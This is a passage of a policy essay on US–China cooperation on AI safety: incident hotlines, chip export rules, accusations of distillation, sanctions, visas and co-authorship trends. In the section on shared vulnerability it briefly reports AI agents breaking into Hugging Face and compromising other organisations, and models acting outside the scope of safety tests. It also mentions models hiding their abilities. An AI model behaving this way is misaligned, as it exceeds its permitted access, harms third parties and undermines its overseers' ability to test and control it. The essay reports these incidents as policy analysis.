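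American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts in more than one crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call and the Chinese minister declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation.

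These cases suggest that officials may not dare to speak before their leaders have agreed on a position, or that leaders may show their anger by refusing a call. More telephones would solve neither problem. Giving technical staff standing permission to exchange facts might solve the first, and could make the second less likely by separating routine warnings from conversations between ministers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese and American armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and intend to speed up that work. It is unclear how the memorandum would connect to the AI channel.

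Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone, because written messages left less room for mistakes in translation. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour to check that the line worked and that someone was there.

A less famous agreement from 1971 is a better model for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. An equivalent for AI would oblige a government to warn of a runaway system and help stop it. In 1987 the two countries added permanently staffed centres, which later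 handled thousands of routine arms control messages.

A warning can also fail after it reaches the other government, as one did in Russia in January 1995. Norway had notified Russia and other countries before launching a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The crews took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in such an alert. An AI warning would fail in the same way if it reached a ministry in Beijing or Washington but not the company whose systems were at risk.

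A communication channel between rival governments is most useful when neither side wanted the incident, since it cannot make a government admit to something it did deliberately. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a channel set up for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia acknowledged the message, but the governments still disagreed about who was responsible for the interference.

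### Supporters and sceptics

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua CISS, told Lim and Kok that the alert system could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. He argues that it requires the two countries only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early. The argument resembles the one for sharing nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union.

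The comparison holds for sending a simple warning, but trust matters when the receiver has to act on it. Chan warns that distrust could hinder even limited technical exchanges. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the mechanism is easily achievable but asks whether the two countries would use it effectively. Harjani also expects it to do little to reduce competition, because companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage. That is probably right, though a channel can prevent a misunderstanding without slowing research.

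George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, considers the New York meeting a success because the two sides agreed to keep talking. He expects substantive results only after they have built trust, and suggests leaving harder subjects such as AI weapons for later meetings. But the Shenzhen understanding on military AI came only two months later, before the governments had published the basic rules of the channel, which suggests that leaders can agree on a broad principle faster than officials can settle practical details.

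MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices on risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. These limits would make the talks easier to sustain and suit an incident channel well. But they would also exclude some of China's main grievances, so Beijing might lose interest if the exchanges offered it nothing else.

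Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss a more demanding topic, the requirements developers must meet before they release a system. This overlaps with Bessent's wish to compare testing methods, but requirements would bind companies, which could ignore methods that were only exchanged. Such requirements would also address a limit of the incident channel, which is used only after something has gone wrong. However, the Hugging Face agents were still in training and testing, so requirements that applied just before release would have come too late for them. To cover such cases, the governments would have to discuss how companies contain their models during development, and both countries' laboratories are more secretive about that.

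## How competition limits joint work

American and Chinese laboratories compete for customers, so they would be secretive about their security even if their governments were on good terms. The governments have also restricted chips, models, institutions and people. Most of these restrictions have other purposes, but they also make joint safety research harder.

### Chip controls in 2026

The United States loosened its policy on advanced chips at the start of 2026 and tightened it at the end. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence for China with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the company's best. Under strict conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China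 and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to stop blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely.

In July, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also limiting imports. In August, Beijing finally let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in its third quarter. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China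 Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies can train AI models on chips outside China. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters generally need a licence to supply a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. But Chinese companies can also rent chips, and the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. Data centres and exporters must check whether their customers are owned or controlled from countries under American arms embargoes, which include China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect three days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

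China's foreign ministry called the US chip export rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule came out in the week of Trump's visit to Shenzhen (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026), but the visit went ahead.

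China also kept its side of an existing trade truce. Five days after the summit, it extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of a near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (People's Daily, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Earlier that month, it had extended its waivers on rare-earth controls by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). These extensions avoided an immediate crisis, but they are far too short to plan a two-year research project around.

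The chip rules affect safety research most directly when researchers share machines. If Singapore used American chips to build one of the secure testing facilities that the Singapore Consensus recommends, and Chinese developers were among its users, the operator would have to get a licence for the chips and screen the users. Officials might well grant the licence, but the operator could not count on it.

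Export controls also make verification devices look suspicious. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the chip had any. Engineers who propose a chip that proves compliance with a treaty will face the same suspicion, especially if the country that restricts chip exports also designs the device.

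### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but the large American companies forbid customers to distill them into competing ones. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI).

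The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens from American models, starting no later than late 2024. The companies got around regional blocks through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", and teams of developers shared subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and believe it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction.

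The advisory's dates conflict. It lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek had released R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated V3 later, so the agencies may have merged separate episodes. The accusation may still be true, but the mistake gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss it.

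Without going into detail about the US claims, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Mao also called for more cooperation. The accusation did not stop the official talks, and Scott Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York less than two weeks later.

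It may do more harm to technical work, because safety testing can look like distillation. Evaluators often send a model thousands of similar questions from a new account. The agencies advise companies to watch for such heavy use and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A Chinese evaluator mistaken for a distiller would get misleading answers and might publish a wrong result in good faith. The agencies also list the extraction of a model's written-out reasoning as a distillation tactic. A company that hides this reasoning from competitors also hides it from outside researchers, who use it to look for signs of deception.

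Some of the accused companies are the ones most needed for joint safety work. Zhipu reviewed the 2025 Safety Report, a co-founder of StepFun signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and Alibaba employees contributed to the second Singapore Consensus. An American developer that wanted to compare testing methods with them would now have to justify doing so to its security staff, and possibly to Congress.

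### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China had investigated for seven months. According to the select committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation covered the models' origins, possible distillation, and whether American companies have a cheap domestic alternative. The chairs found that companies are adopting the Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to adapt and close to the best American systems. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

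The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect the models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. In October, the federal government had already ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI. China's commerce ministry objected and defended the companies' safety record, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

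Testing a model is different from using it in a product, and the chairs cite a government assessment of one of Zhipu's models. But officials and contractors who have just removed Chinese software may not want to install it again for an experiment with Chinese partners. Losing such experiments would matter, because both sides can run an open-weight model without either revealing a secret one.

The report's strongest evidence also supports talking to Beijing. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairs also cite recent attacks on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking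 tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Congress can bar American agencies from using these models, but criminals will still be able to get them. Only the developer or the Chinese government can require more tests before the next model is released. The chairs' recommendations fall under five headings, including building an American alternative, punishing illicit extraction and working with allies, but no heading mentions raising the matter with China.

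### Sanctions lists, research security and visas

Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or unpublished technology to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Published research is exempt, so an American scientist can write a paper with a colleague at a listed institute. But lawyers and administrators often impose stricter limits than the rules require. After the department listed Huawei in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then lifted the ban within days once officials clarified the rules.

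The list now includes organisations that have worked on safety with Western scientists. The department listed the Beijing Academy of AI a year after the academy was the partner for the March 2024 IDAIS meeting. It listed Zhipu in January 2025, the same month that the Safety Report Zhipu had reviewed was published. No Chinese developer reviewed the next edition. Nobody has shown that the listing caused this, but it could plausibly have made either side more cautious.

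The list could soon affect many more organisations. A September 2025 rule extends the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, so a university would have to check a partner's owners against the list as well as the partner itself. The department suspended the rule two months later as part of the trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

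Official scientific ties have also narrowed. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, but only for basic research, and the United States excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. Scientists can still work together without the agreement, but joint research on AI safety no longer has an obvious official channel.

Visa rules limit who can meet. From June 2020 the United States refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it thought supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Much of America's AI research depends on Chinese researchers. The Carnegie Endowment uses a sample of 675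 researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions.

These rules can also discourage people who have done nothing wrong. Yu Xie and colleagues analysed a 2021–2022 survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 65% were worried about collaborating with China. An advocacy group ran the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

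### What co-authorship data show

Joint papers are the best available measure of how well scientific ties have held up. Studies usually count a paper as joint if its authors work at institutions in both countries, whatever their nationality.

In AI safety research, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American researchers and remained so as of their 2025 paper. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. These findings therefore do not suggest that American researchers avoided Chinese colleagues in particular, but the data end before the accusations and rules of 2026.

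Trends in science as a whole may not hold for AI. Joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers in general rose by 7%, according to Japanese government analysts cited by ETO, a research group that tracks emerging technologies. ETO found no such fall in AI.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) counts pairs of co-authors in different countries across five AI subfields. About 12.4% of these pairs join an author in the United States with one in China, the largest share for any two countries. The United States takes part in about 34.6% of all international collaboration and China in 29.8%. If these percentages have the same base, about 36% of America's international collaboration in AI is with China, and about 42% of China's is with the United States.

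In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Marina Zhang, an associate professor in Australia, says the joint share of publications has been declining. Some of the decline could reflect growth in China's output. Authors based in China wrote 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double their share in 2020. If China's output doubled while the number of joint papers stayed the same, the joint share of Chinese papers would halve without anyone ending a collaboration. But some Chinese scientists do want more distance. A member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee wrote on a Chinese social network that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

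Research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field, shows why raw counts need care. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 29 joint papers between the United States and Britain but only 13 between the United States and China. Dividing by each country's total output gives a different impression:

| Country | Papers on AI bias | Joint papers with the United States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 79 | 29 | 37% |
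| Germany | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| China | 60 | 13 | 22% |

China works with the United States about as often as Germany, an American ally, does. China's low count of joint work in this field is probably due more to how little its researchers publish on fairness than to politics.

Co-authorship data do not cover the work that governments worry about most. Scientists seldom publish tests of what a model knows about weapons, and companies often keep their safety research private. Academic ties in AI have held up better than the political relationship, but co-authorship data do not show whether a joint test of a frontier model has become harder to arrange.

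### The American case against cooperation

Espionage is the most concrete American fear. In March 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about its AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Ding had access to the files as an employee, without any joint research project. Joint work on published tests would add little to the risk of espionage, but visits to data centres or access to unreleased models would add more.

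Critics also expect one side to share more than the other, as Chinese law illustrates. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry within two days. No one there may share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. In a joint study of AI-enabled hacking, American scientists could therefore share discoveries of a kind that their Chinese colleagues could not legally share in return, and some of what the Americans shared might reach Chinese officials. The best response is to choose other subjects, or ones where the United States benefits even if it gets nothing back, as it did when it shared weapon locks with the Soviet Union.

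Some Americans suspect that talks serve mainly to slow the United States. If American developers promised longer tests before each release while Chinese developers made no such promise or broke theirs, the American lead would shrink. This is a serious objection to an unverified limit on development, but a weak one to the existing arrangements, because neither the incident channel nor the understanding on military decisions restricts how fast a company may train a model.

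Former officials argue that the talks give the United States an advantage. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said they give Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that without them the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptical senators, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less at the next meeting.

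In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up, but also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", as Lim and Kok reported. The two views are compatible if a lead is treated as time that can be spent on safety. A country that is a year ahead can use some months this way and remain ahead, which a country level with its rival cannot do. People who think this way usually fear that a one-party state with the best AI would use it for surveillance at home and military pressure abroad.

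Anthropic competes with the accused Chinese companies, so Amodei has a commercial interest in keeping them behind, though his argument could still be right. He argues against helping China catch up, but this does not rule out warnings about incidents or sharing methods that make systems safer without making them more capable. He also treats chip controls as part of a safety strategy, which Beijing is very unlikely to accept.

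### The Chinese case against American policy

Many in China believe that the United States wants to widen its lead over China and uses security, including AI safety, as a pretext. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Chinese officials say they take safety seriously but object to measures that would stop China from catching up.

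Much of the evidence for this view comes from American officials. The November chip rule states that it will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. On the day the distillation advisory came out, Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us". Johnson connects the rule with growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design, but a Chinese company cannot earn an exemption by testing its models for those dangers, because the licence requirement depends on who owns or controls the company.

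Defenders of the chip controls reply that the controls are also meant to hold back China's armed forces and are not primarily a safety measure. A company with excellent safety tests could still supply an army. On this view, "pretext" is the wrong word, because the Commerce Department states openly that it wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. China has also restricted the trade. After the United States opened a limited route for H200 sales in January, Beijing rationed the imports, presumably to protect its own chipmakers.

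Advanced AI also poses risks in China. Xi Jinping has warned of loss of control, and Chinese scientists have signed statements more alarming than anything the Trump administration has published. But officials in Beijing have to judge an American safety proposal by its effect on Chinese companies. They will accept a proposal that burdens both countries about equally, such as a common format for incident reports, more readily than a limit on computing power, which would preserve China's disadvantage.

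Each side fears that safety talks will hold it back, the Americans because they are ahead and the Chinese because they are behind. These fears are reasonable for an agreement to limit development, but they don't apply to an exchange that leaves the pace of development unchanged.

### Shared vulnerability in place of trust

Sun Chenghao argues that the incident channel needs a recognition of shared vulnerability before it needs trust. That argument became easier to defend in the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents at developers in both the United States and China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and evaluators caught Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 acting outside the scope of safety tests. Chinese and American officials can no longer assume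 that runaway agents will come only from American developers.

As with the Cold War weapon locks, the argument is strongest where a country gains even if its rival does nothing in return. Examples include warning a rival about a runaway agent and publishing a test that helps foreign developers notice when a model is hiding its abilities.

The argument is much weaker for promises to hold back, because formal models of racing suggest that governments that agree on the danger may still race if they suspect each other of cheating. Countries that share a danger may also not face it equally. If American companies build the most capable agents, China may consider itself mainly a potential victim and expect the United States to do most of the work.

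### How rivalry shapes domestic safety rules

Competition also affects what each government asks of its own companies. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow frontier development and wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund.

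The Chinese evidence is less direct. Chinese officials talk more about American "suppression" than about winning a race, and they rarely name the United States as the reason for avoiding a particular rule. But in April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. The State Council's legislative plan for that year also dropped the general AI law that earlier plans had listed. Xi asked for safety rules and early-warning systems in the same speech, so competition is at most part of the explanation.

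Rivalry can also produce safety rules. The Trump administration set up its pre-release review of frontier models even though it distrusts regulation, and fear of foreign hackers gives developers a strong reason to protect their models' weights. Such rules tend to cover dangers that a rival or a criminal could exploit. Competition gives governments less reason to act on slower harms, such as the effects of AI companions on lonely users, because no foreign power obviously gains from them.

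The American distillation claims are hard to reconcile with the argument that the United States cannot risk slowing down. If the three agencies are right that copying American models is the core of Chinese development, slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too. They could catch up, but would then have nothing better to copy. If the agencies are wrong and Chinese companies can advance by themselves, the United States would lose more by pausing, but Bessent's assurance that China can never get ahead would no longer hold.
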